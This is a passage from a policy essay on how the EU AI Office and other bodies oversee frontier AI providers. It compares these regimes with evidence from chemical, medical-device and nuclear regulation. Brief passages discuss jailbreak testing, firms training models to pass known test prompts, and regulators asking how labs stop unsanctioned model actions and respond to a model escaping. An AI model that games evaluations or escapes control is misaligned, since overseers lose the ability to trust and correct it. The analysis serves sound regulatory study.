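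The mapping therefore only partly supports the critics of consensus standards. Appointed experts turned voluntary practices into commitments with deadlines, which ISO's committee had not done. But, much like ETSI in its security specification, they often worked from practices that several companies had already described publicly.

### The case for letting providers choose

A provider usually knows far more about its model than any drafter could, including how it trained the model, what the model tends to get wrong and how customers use it. A uniform rule can be useless for some of the models it covers. Suppose the Code required every provider to filter its model's outputs. An inspector could easily check this, and the filter might work well for a model that people can reach only through the provider's website. But if the provider publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the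 filter, and removing dangerous material from the training data might help more. Measure 5.1 instead requires safeguards that suit the method of release.

Discretion also leaves room for better methods. Under the sixth recital, a company's method should count as an advance in the state of the art if the company can show that it achieves equal or better safety more efficiently. The recital's example is limiting biological risks without unduly reducing a model's usefulness in medicine. That takes more technical work than blocking every question about viruses, and companies would have no reason to attempt it if a rule simply required them to block those questions.

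In return, the company must justify its choices in writing. Its Model Report must describe all its safety mitigations, explain how they meet Measure 5.1 and state their limitations. Under Measure 10.1, the company must also record its key decisions and its reasons for relying on a particular best practice or newer method, and give these records to the AI Office on request. An executive who has to sign an explanation of why 50 successful jailbreaks in 1,000 attempts is acceptable may decide to fix the model first. The explanation will also remain on record if the model later causes harm.

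The company that knows a model best also has the most to gain from releasing it, which weakens this argument. Even a sincere justification can be wrong, because people who have spent a year building something tend to believe that it works. Discretion is easiest to defend when nobody knows the best method but outsiders can still measure the result. With safety mitigations, clearly nobody knows the best method, and outsiders can only partly measure the result.

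The Code could have standardised the test while leaving the choice of safeguards open. For example, it could have required every signatory to test its model against the same set of jailbreak prompts and report the share that succeeded to the AI Office. The chairs' worry about gaming would apply to this too, since a company that knew the prompts could train its model to pass. An outside body could reduce this risk by keeping the prompts secret and changing them regularly, though it would have to keep up with attackers' methods.

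## Who checks how providers use their discretion?

How much freedom a word like "appropriate" gives a company depends on who can overrule the company's choices. For example, the developer whose model raised novices' success rate by 15 percentage points had set its own limit at 25. It adds a safety margin of 5 points and releases the model because the total of 20 is below its limit. A certification auditor, the AI Office and California's attorney general could each look into this decision, but only the AI Office has clear authority to tell the company that 5 points is too few.

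### Three reviewers of one safety margin

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays the certification body that audits it. The auditors interview staff and read internal records, so they may learn more about daily practice than a regulator who works only from documents. If they find a serious failure to conform, the company has to correct it before it gets the certificate. The certification body can later suspend or withdraw the certificate, but it can't stop the company from releasing an AI system.

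A certification body with a reputation for failing its clients might lose them to a more lenient competitor. Accreditation is the main protection against this pressure to be lenient. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks the certification bodies, observes some of their audits and can withdraw its approval. But accreditation only helps to keep auditors honest. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves risk limits to the company, so even a completely independent auditor would have no clause to cite against the 25-point limit or the 5-point margin.

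California's attorney general, who isn't paid by the companies, can sue a large developer under SB 53 for up to $1 million per violation, for example if it fails to publish a framework, makes a materially false statement about its risks or breaks its own framework. The attorney general can also subpoena internal documents that the public never sees. A violation would be easy to prove if the framework promised a margin of 10 points and the company used 5, but if it promised only "an appropriate margin", the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that 5 points broke that promise. The statute sets no acceptable level of risk, so a company that publishes a lenient limit and keeps to it is unlikely to be sued over that limit.

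The AI Office enforces Article 55 of the Act, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It can therefore argue that a provider's framework was too lax to meet that duty, even if the provider followed it perfectly.

| | Certification auditor | AI Office | California attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company | The public | The public |
| What the reviewer can see | Staff and records within the certificate's scope | The full framework and Model Report, further documents on request, and the model itself in an evaluation | The published framework, and internal documents under subpoena |
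| Strongest response | Refuse or withdraw the certificate | Have the Commission fine the company or take the model off the market | Sue for a civil penalty |
| Can the reviewer reject the 5-point margin? | Not if it fits the company's own criteria | Yes, subject to review by a court | Only if it breaks a published promise |

### From asking to ordering

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office depended largely on companies' goodwill. In March, an official complained that larger providers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi 2026, MLex). In May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after "four to five meetings" about it. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

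The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where the dialogues aren't sufficient. The Commission's online edition of the Act sets out those powers in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. The developer in the example would probably have to hand over the analysis behind its 5-point margin.

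If the answers aren't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. It can also use this power to investigate a systemic risk, particularly when its scientific panel raises an alert. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and everything the company's employees can reach. The European Commission can make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such an evaluation is a much stronger check than an outside evaluation under the Code, where the company chooses the evaluator and negotiates the confidentiality terms.

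Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and EU representatives. Surprisingly, this power doesn't extend to Article 55, which sets out the duties on systemic risk. Before requesting measures to reduce such a risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It therefore can't use Article 93 to request a larger margin just because it disagrees with the one in a Model Report. The article doesn't attach this condition to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, but every measure must be "necessary and appropriate", and a company would surely challenge a recall based on paperwork alone.

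Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may order interim measures in an emergency, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It may do so only if there is a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks convincing at first sight, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

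Article 93 also lets a company settle. During a dialogue with the AI Office, it can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. The developer might commit to a 12-point margin and an outside biological evaluation for every new model. Once binding, these commitments would work much like a specific practice written for one company, though no committee or drafting group would have agreed to them. If the company broke them, the Commission could reopen any proceedings it had closed.

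The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The same 3% ceiling applies to refusing information or access, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a maximum of 1% for those offences.

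The Commission can fine a company only for acting intentionally or negligently, so an honest disagreement about the word "appropriate" may not justify a fine. A company that had carefully analysed its 5-point margin, consulted experts and kept the records could argue that it was at worst mistaken, not negligent. The Code's process requirements may therefore protect the company as well as the public. The Commission must also send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

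### Signing, signing part, and refusing

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act.

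Meta rejected the Code but has the same legal duties as other providers. It has to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and the Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest doing this through a gap analysis. In such an analysis, a company compares its measures with the Code's and explains why they still satisfy the Act where they differ. Meta could therefore release a model without an outside evaluation, but it might have to explain to the AI Office what it did instead. This gives the Code some influence over Meta despite the company's refusal to sign it.

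Under the same guidelines, according to Christoph, signatories can expect more trust, while other providers can expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. So signing mostly changes how the AI Office supervises a company. It could also affect a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account, though it doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower it. A signatory that kept its commitments could presumably expect a lower fine, but one that broke them would find it harder to claim that it hadn't known what to do.

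Providers in both groups have until 2 August 2027 to make the models they released before August 2025 comply, as the Future of Life Institute notes.

### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used its formal powers within a month of receiving them, when it requested information from AI companies. Wright (2026), in the law-firm newsletter *AI Round-Up*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while an article on the legal site Mondaq gives 29 August. The later date is too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests. 29 August was a Saturday, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the confusion. The earlier date fits the spokesman's statement,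 but only Wright gives it.

The EU sent two sets of requests, according to Mondaq. One asked about safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data or taken part in the informal dialogues. Several news reports merge the two. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), for example, describes more than 30 companies receiving questions mostly about safety and copyright. Two separate sets seem more plausible, since the Code's chairs expected only five to fifteen providers to have models with systemic risk.

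The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Wright lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the reported recipients of the security requests. Those requests also covered how the companies stop models from taking unsanctioned actions and what they do when a model escapes. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Whether a provider received a request is therefore weak evidence about its conduct.

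The questions on outside evaluation and monitoring cover some of the Code's vaguest wording, such as the requirement that a company give an "adequate number" of evaluators free access to its model. If one company reports two evaluators and a comparable one reports fifteen, the AI Office can ask the first why two were enough. The drafters removed most of the Code's criteria for comparing companies, but the AI Office can partly make up for this by comparing all the companies' answers.

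On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). No finding, order or fine based on them is publicly known. The lack of public action is weak evidence of how strict the AI Office will be. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against X within months of gaining its powers, but Christoph notes that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. X's first fine, of €120 million, came in December 2025, two years after the case began.

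### From a vague duty to a checklist

A regulator can also narrow a company's discretion by explaining how it interprets a rule. On 28 October 2026 the Commission published a report on Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 divides this responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Measure 8.2 requires appropriate resources for each, and Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture.

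The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these measures much as a lawyer would interpret a statute, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies the general EU law principles of *proportionality*, under which a duty should not go further than its aim requires, and *effet utile*, which favours a reading that gives the rule practical effect. The report then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities for each measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

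A company might give the job of risk assurance, which means checking that its risk management works, to one employee who can't see the test results. This satisfies a literal reading of Measure 8.1, because someone has the job, but Measure 8.2 lists access to information among the resources that person needs. A check by someone who can't see the evidence has no practical effect. Proportionality might still allow a small provider to manage with one person where a large one needs a team. Ordinary legal reasoning can therefore turn "appropriate resources" into a fairly definite minimum without amending the Code.

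The checklist only makes recommendations, so a company may depart from it. But signatories have agreed to read the chapter in line with AI Office guidance, and the AI Office could ask a company to explain any item it skipped. The checklist could also affect fines, because a company that ignored it in 2027 would find it harder to deny negligence than it would have in 2025, when the checklist didn't exist.

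Commitment 8 was probably one of the easier parts of the Code to clarify, because other industries have long experience of dividing responsibility for risk. A similar checklist for Measure 4.1 could include whether a company had allowed for errors in its tests and for later improvements in the model. But somebody would still have to choose the maximum acceptable biological risk, because the ordinary meaning of "appropriate" doesn't specify one.

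### Few staff, and little for outsiders to see

The AI Office has more than 140 employees, of whom over 40 work in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in a reply to the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Code's chairs had called for 100 safety staff. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists safety as one of six units, alongside units for robotics, health and innovation policy, so the total staff count is a poor guide to how many people supervise providers.

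Forty people would be about three to eight for each of the five to fifteen providers the chairs expected. That may be enough to read every Model Report and question the weak ones. It is much less likely to be enough if several companies release models in the same month, or if the AI Office wants to run its own trials. The office's workload has also grown, because recent amendments to the Act made it responsible for supervising AI systems that providers build on their own models. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

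Outside experts can fill some of the gap, and the Commission can appoint them directly from its 60-member scientific panel. But Christoph describes the supply of people who can evaluate frontier models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff. Many of the most experienced evaluators have probably worked for the companies recently, so the independence rules could exclude some of them.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well the AI Office does its job. Companies send it their Model Reports in confidence, it holds its dialogues in private, and the Commission keeps secret which companies receive its requests. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full report could show attackers where a model's safeguards are weak. But the public can't tell whether the office examined the 5-point margin and found it reasonable or didn't read the report at all.

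Businesses that build products on a model have a formal right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, and the scientific panel can raise an alert. A researcher who suspects that a margin is too small has no equivalent right and no access to the report that would confirm it. If the AI Office privately persuades one developer to raise its margin from 5 points to 12, other developers also won't learn that 5 was too low.

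## When do specific rules make organisations safer than process rules?

Every developer would learn at once from a published minimum margin that 5 points was too low. But the minimum would make models safer only if a fixed number worked better than each company's own analysis, and no AI regulator has tried one for long enough to find out. Chemical plants, factories and hospitals have worked under both specific rules and process rules for decades, and researchers have measured how their pollution, injuries and accidents changed. Most of these studies compare organisations that follow a process requirement with organisations that don't, so they are better evidence on when procedures work than on whether a specific practice would have worked better.

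### Plans that the law requires

In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to review their production processes and to set goals and procedures for reducing toxic chemicals. The laws didn't specify how much to reduce or how. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 plants inside and outside these states. Plants under the planning laws cut the total weight of their toxic releases more than the others did, and were more likely to prevent pollution at its source. Massachusetts, one of the 14, didn't require firms to follow the plans they wrote, but the pooled result doesn't show how Massachusetts did on its own.

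Most research on process rules has to account for the possibility that careful firms volunteered for a standard and would have improved without it. Bennear's study largely avoids this problem because state law determined which plants had to plan. But states chose whether to pass these laws, and a state that passed one may also have started inspecting factories more often. Following the same plants over time removes the effect of constant differences between states, but not the effect of other policies that began in the same years.

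### Certificates that firms choose

ISO 14001, which covers environmental management, is the well-studied standard most similar to ISO/IEC 42001. Under it, a firm sets its own targets, runs its own procedures and can pay an outside body to certify them. The Pacific Institute, an environmental research group, points out that the standard doesn't limit the pollutants a firm may discharge.

ISO 14001 certification may still reduce emissions. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act classes as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. To separate the effect of the standard from differences between the firms that adopt it and those that don't, they controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and legal violations, and modelled the decision to join.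 In a companion study of nearly 3,700 facilities, Potoski and Prakash (2005) concluded that certified facilities complied with the law better than they would have without certification.

Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, list four studies that found no relationship between adopting ISO 14001 and environmental performance. They suggest that some heavy polluters may seek a certificate to reduce public pressure and avoid inspections.

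The results may also differ because some firms apply the standard more seriously than others. In one comparison, facilities that implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly performed better than uncertified ones, but those that implemented it badly didn't, and certified facilities as a whole had no significant advantage. This doesn't prove that the standard caused the better performance, because managers who implement it thoroughly probably care about pollution anyway. Thorough and poor implementers also receive the same certificate, so a customer can't use it to tell them apart.

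Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, compared injuries at companies that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with injuries at matched companies that didn't, using a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian firms. Injury rates fell slightly among adopters, but total injury costs didn't. Levine and Toffel matched companies partly on their injuries, injury costs, payroll and employment in the previous two years (appendix). This removes much of the difference between careful and careless firms, but those records wouldn't show whether a company had just hired a more safety-minded manager. Adopters also grew faster and were far more likely to survive, so they had good commercial reasons to want the certificate regardless of its effect on safety.

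### A code without penalties

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in response to its poor reputation after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when a gas leak at a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association adopted the programme in 1989 and required every member to take part. It contained over 100 management practices. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes how the programme made managers assess accident risks, write an emergency plan, train employees and inform neighbours, without requiring any particular technology or level of performance. Members assessed their own progress each year. By the end of the 1990s, the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

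In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox examined 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical release by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. Members were dirtier than non-members when the programme began, and then improved more slowly. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's permanent characteristics, but that control relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. They concluded that the code had probably not helped, but were cautious about claiming that it had done harm.

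Their explanation is that membership can serve as a smoke screen. If every firm displays the same commitment and nobody checks it, outsiders find it harder to identify the worst polluters, who then face less pressure to improve.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought that this earlier work hadn't dealt adequately with firms' reasons for joining, so they used pressures on a firm's other plants to estimate the effect of membership. For example, if local politics make a company clean up a factory in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the company. If it joins, its factory in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. The effect of membership can be measured at plants like the one in Louisiana, provided that the company doesn't simply bring its new methods there from New Jersey. Across 2,735 plants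 between 1988 and 2001, the 95% confidence interval for the effect ran from a 2% reduction in pollution intensity to a 12% increase, so even at the favourable end the benefit is very small.

The same researchers got a quite different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership in the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction, which implies about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants without it. When members were matched with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 15% of the same baseline. Both methods suggest that membership reduced accidents, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

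An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. This probably explains much of the difference. A company has its own reasons to follow a good safety procedure, but it may treat a pollution procedure as paperwork unless somebody checks the result.

A later change to the programme gives this idea some support. From 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) compared changes in accidents at members' plants and other plants, using 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010, and found that certification had no significant effect. But they cite separate evidence that members reduced their pollution more after certification began. They suggest that outside certification helps where a voluntary code isn't already working,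 but does little where firms would follow the code anyway. The evidence for this pattern is only suggestive, because this was a conference paper and the accident and pollution results come from different studies.

### The breast implants that passed

Outside checks can also fail if the auditor looks at the wrong things. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind, and hundreds of thousands of women received its products. EU law required PIP to have a quality system covering design, manufacture and final inspection. A *notified body*, an assessor designated by a member state, had to approve and monitor that system, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to do this.

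TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It assessed the quality system but never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. French authorities discovered the fraud in March 2010.

A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it could have learned from delivery notes and invoices that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15, 2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law.

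An auditor who never opens an implant or reads an invoice is unlikely to come across such evidence, which weakens this rule. EU legislators have since made the auditor's duties more specific. Under the 2017 medical devices regulation, manufacturers still run a quality system, but notified bodies must also carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years and test a sample of the products.

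An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could make a similar mistake by reading a company's records of how it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, but never testing the model with such a request. The Code's five random samples from each evaluation offer modest protection against this.

### How specific rules fail

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is a specific practice that did well at first but later disappointed. It has staff stop before, during and after an operation to confirm facts such as the patient's identity and the site of the incision. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports that deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8% after the checklist was introduced at eight hospitals in eight countries.

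Hospitals in Ontario then adopted such checklists under a public reporting requirement, and nearly all reported using them almost every time. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after adoption. The death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

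Some of the difference may come from weaknesses in the first study, which had no control group, and Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent. But staff at the first eight hospitals may also have used the checklist to start a conversation, while many in Ontario just ticked the boxes. A company could treat outside evaluation as a box to tick too, by hiring a qualified tester, giving it 20 business days and ignoring the results. A company can also follow the letter of a numerical threshold by staying just below it. American factories must report their releases of a listed chemical if they use more than 10,000 pounds of it in a year, so a factory can avoid reporting by using 9,900.

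Specific rules also become obsolete. In 1977 the US government adopted an encryption standard with a 56-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found such a key in 56 hours. The government didn't withdraw the standard until 2005. An organisation required only to "protect confidential files adequately" would have had good reason to change its encryption years earlier.

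A detailed list can also distract people from risks that aren't on it. Before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American regulators and the nuclear industry concentrated on accidents in which a large pipe breaks. The accident began with a much smaller leak through a stuck valve, which the operators misunderstood. The presidential commission on the accident criticised both the preoccupation with large breaks and the belief that a plant was safe if it met the regulations. The Code lowers this risk by requiring companies to search for systemic risks beyond the four it names. However, companies must set risk tiers for those four, which will probably get most of the attention.

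### Which of the Code's numbers will age?

The Code's fixed numbers don't all depend on technology in the same way.

| Number in the Code | What could overtake it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit encryption of stored weights | Much faster computers | Ages very slowly |
| A minimum attacker with ten people and up to €1 million | Cheaper tools for attackers | The number can stay, but companies need stronger defences to meet it |
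| Five days to report a cybersecurity breach | Attacks that spread within hours | Companies can still comply, but the report becomes less useful |
| 20 business days for outside tests, as an example | Models that work on a single task for days | Ages quickly |
| Model Report updates every six months | More frequent releases and updates | Ages, though major changes require an earlier update |
| Only minor increases in benchmark scores | Models that reach the top of the scale | The rule survives, but the measurement stops working |

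The 256-bit figure leaves a very large margin against key searches. A search of at most 2^56 keys broke the 56-bit standard, while even a large quantum computer using the best known general method would need about 2^128 steps to find a 256-bit key. A flaw in the encryption method itself is a greater danger than faster hardware.

The description of the attacker fixes their budget and staff but not what they can do, so the rule gets stricter as the danger grows, which an exact list of security products would not do. If AI tools halve the price of a given attack every year, an operation that costs €4 million in 2025 will cost €1 million in 2027. A company that was safe from a €1 million attacker in 2025 could then fail to meet the rule unless it improved its defences.

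The time allowed for testing has no such adjustment. In twenty business days, an evaluator can run a test task that takes the model an hour many times and look for rare failures, but can run one that takes a working week only four times in succession. Running copies in parallel helps, but somebody still has to read the results.

The benchmark comparisons behind the exemption for similarly safe models will probably hold up worst as models improve. Suppose the reference model answers 97 of 100 biology questions correctly and the new one answers 99. The new model scores only two points higher but makes a third as many errors, and the extra questions it answers may cover the problems that stop amateurs from making a weapon. Once both models score 100, the benchmark can't detect any further difference. The AI Office could then argue that the test is no longer relevant and that the company needs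 a harder one, but it would first have to notice the problem, which wouldn't be apparent from the wording of the rule.

### Six years or three

An outdated number in a rule causes less trouble if it can be replaced soon. If ISO's members decided on a new edition of ISO/IEC 42001 at its five-yearly review around the end of 2028, the default voting periods alone would last until about September 2029, and drafting could add a year or two. ISO can publish an amendment sooner, but full revisions often take longer than the schedule suggests. ISO 14001, first published in 1996, was revised in 2004 and then again in 2015. A vague text can remain usable over those eleven years more easily than one full of benchmark scores.

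The first of the Code's recommended two-yearly reviews would fall in July 2027. If redrafting again took eleven months, a new text could be ready in June 2028, almost three years after the original. That is about half the time ISO would need, but several generations of models can appear in three years.

The AI Office can publish guidance in between, as it did with its October 2026 checklist on responsibility for risk. Guidance works best on the Code's vague words. The office can explain that an "appropriate" safeguard now has to stop a new kind of jailbreak, but it can't reinterpret "five days" as "two days". This also makes exact rules more predictable for companies, because the meaning of "appropriate" can change after they have made their plans.

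### Three risks, three answers

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the choice of rule depends on how measurable the results are and how similar and stable the firms are. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply a similar argument to frontier AI. They recommend starting with high-level principles, such as a duty to develop safe systems, and adding specific rules as practice matures. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them.

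Their proposal also depends on a strong regulator. They want regulators to supervise closely how developers interpret the principles, and to build expertise urgently. A weak regulator would struggle to enforce a principle such as "develop safe systems", because it would have to win an argument about what the principle requires before it could establish a breach. The AI Office has about 40 people in its safety unit, so a specific rule that is slightly wrong may serve it better than a principle it has no time to enforce. Schuett and colleagues accept that the right level of detail may differ between requirements, so each duty should be considered separately.

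#### Evaluation

Nobody yet knows the best way to test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, which is a good reason to leave the choice of method open.

But outside testing with full access and enough time will probably remain useful even if every benchmark changes. It is also valuable because a thorough evaluation may delay a release and cost the developer money, while many of the people a missed danger would harm have no connection with the company. This situation resembles the chemical firms' pollution more than their accidents, and outside checks appear to have helped more with pollution.

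A sensible rule would therefore specify who tests, when, and with what access, but let the evaluators choose the method. As particular methods prove effective, the AI Office could require some of them, much as Schuett and colleagues propose. It would also have to retire outdated requirements, which regulators tend to do more slowly than they add new ones.

#### Incident reporting

Incident reporting is the easiest duty to make specific, because every developer can send a report whatever methods it uses, and a suitable deadline hardly depends on the state of AI research.

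Specific reporting rules also make it possible to find out whether other rules work. American researchers could evaluate planning laws and Responsible Care because factories had to report their toxic releases every year. King and Lenox note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. If AI companies report incidents consistently, the AI Office could eventually see which safeguards fail most often and write better rules for them.

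Reported numbers can be misleading, though. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution-prevention plans and toxic releases, better monitoring by regulators can raise or lower the releases that firms report, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. If the AI Office receives twice as many incident reports in 2027 as in 2026, models may have become more dangerous, or companies may be looking harder for incidents. The reporting deadline therefore works only as well as the Code's requirement to search for incidents.

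#### Weight security

Model weight security falls between evaluation and incident reporting in how well specific rules suit it. The methods are mature and the few frontier developers have similar assets to protect, but the regulator can only partly measure how secure the weights are. A list of specific measures that lets developers substitute equivalent ones suits this case, because the methods can change without lowering the level of security required.

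As with chemical accidents, developers have their own reasons to run good procedures, but those reasons aren't always strong enough. Suppose a theft would cost the developer €1 billion and everyone else another €10 billion, and a €30 million upgrade would reduce the chance of a theft by one percentage point. The upgrade would save the developer €10 million on average, which is less than it costs, but the total saving, including the public's, would be €110 million, so it would be worthwhile for society. A rule that sets the minimum attacker developers must defend against can require protection that a developer wouldn't choose on its own.

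### Can evidence from 31,000 factories guide ten developers?

Factory studies can draw on thousands of plants, which lets researchers distinguish a modest change from chance. The Code's safety chapter covers only a handful of providers, so such a change would be harder to detect.

Suppose ten AI developers, with one site each, had serious accidents at the rate implied by the Responsible Care study, about 4.3 a year for every 100 sites. They would have about 4.3 accidents in ten years. A rule that prevented 69% of them would reduce the expected number to 1.3. But if accidents happen independently, there would be a 7% chance of no more than one accident in the decade even without the rule. A rule that prevented 15% would reduce the expected number only to 3.7, a difference nobody would notice. Catastrophes would be much rarer than this, so disaster statistics will probably never show whether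 the Code prevented any. Near misses happen more often, so researchers might learn more from them if companies record them.

Researchers also can't compare signatories with non-signatories the way they compared members and non-members of Responsible Care, because almost every leading Western developer has signed. A comparison with Meta alone would mostly reflect Meta's particular circumstances rather than the effect of signing.

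Measurement is a further obstacle. Factories can weigh their emissions every year, but a panel of 96 experts found in the first International AI Safety Report that even the best available methods for managing AI risks often lack the quantitative risk estimates and guarantees that other safety-critical fields have. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, cites this finding and argues that safety depends on the whole system in which people use a model, including the organisation around it. If he is right, rules that require tests of only the model will miss some dangers, and good organisational procedures still have a place.

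But those procedures may work less well for AI than for chemicals. A factory manager knows which substances enter the building, so a planning law can prompt her to find waste she had overlooked. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that regulation usually assumes a firm can foresee and control its risks, and that autonomous AI weakens both assumptions. Their research, which Microsoft funded, is mainly about firms that use AI rather than develop it. But the problem also affects developers, who can discover a new ability only after training the model. A plan written before training might miss that ability. A plan that requires repeated tests and new decisions should do better, though the tests still have to cover the right abilities.

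Some lessons from the chemical industry should apply to AI more readily than the numbers do, because they concern people's incentives. An AI company can use a certificate to deflect scrutiny as easily as a chemical company can, and both can prepare for an audit if the auditor announces every visit. The chemical evidence is therefore a better guide to where AI needs outside checks than to how much safer those checks would make it.

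Nuclear power may be a closer precedent for frontier AI than chemicals in its number of firms. After Three Mile Island, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox report an earlier scholar's judgement that the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents, and give three reasons why it had better prospects than Responsible Care. It had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and a government regulator could punish a plant that ignored the institute. The regulator once ordered a plant to shut down after the institute shared its assessment. Frontier AI also has few developers and, in Europe, a regulator that can punish them. But these developers compete fiercely, so they have more reason than nuclear operators to keep better safeguards and embarrassing failures from their rivals.
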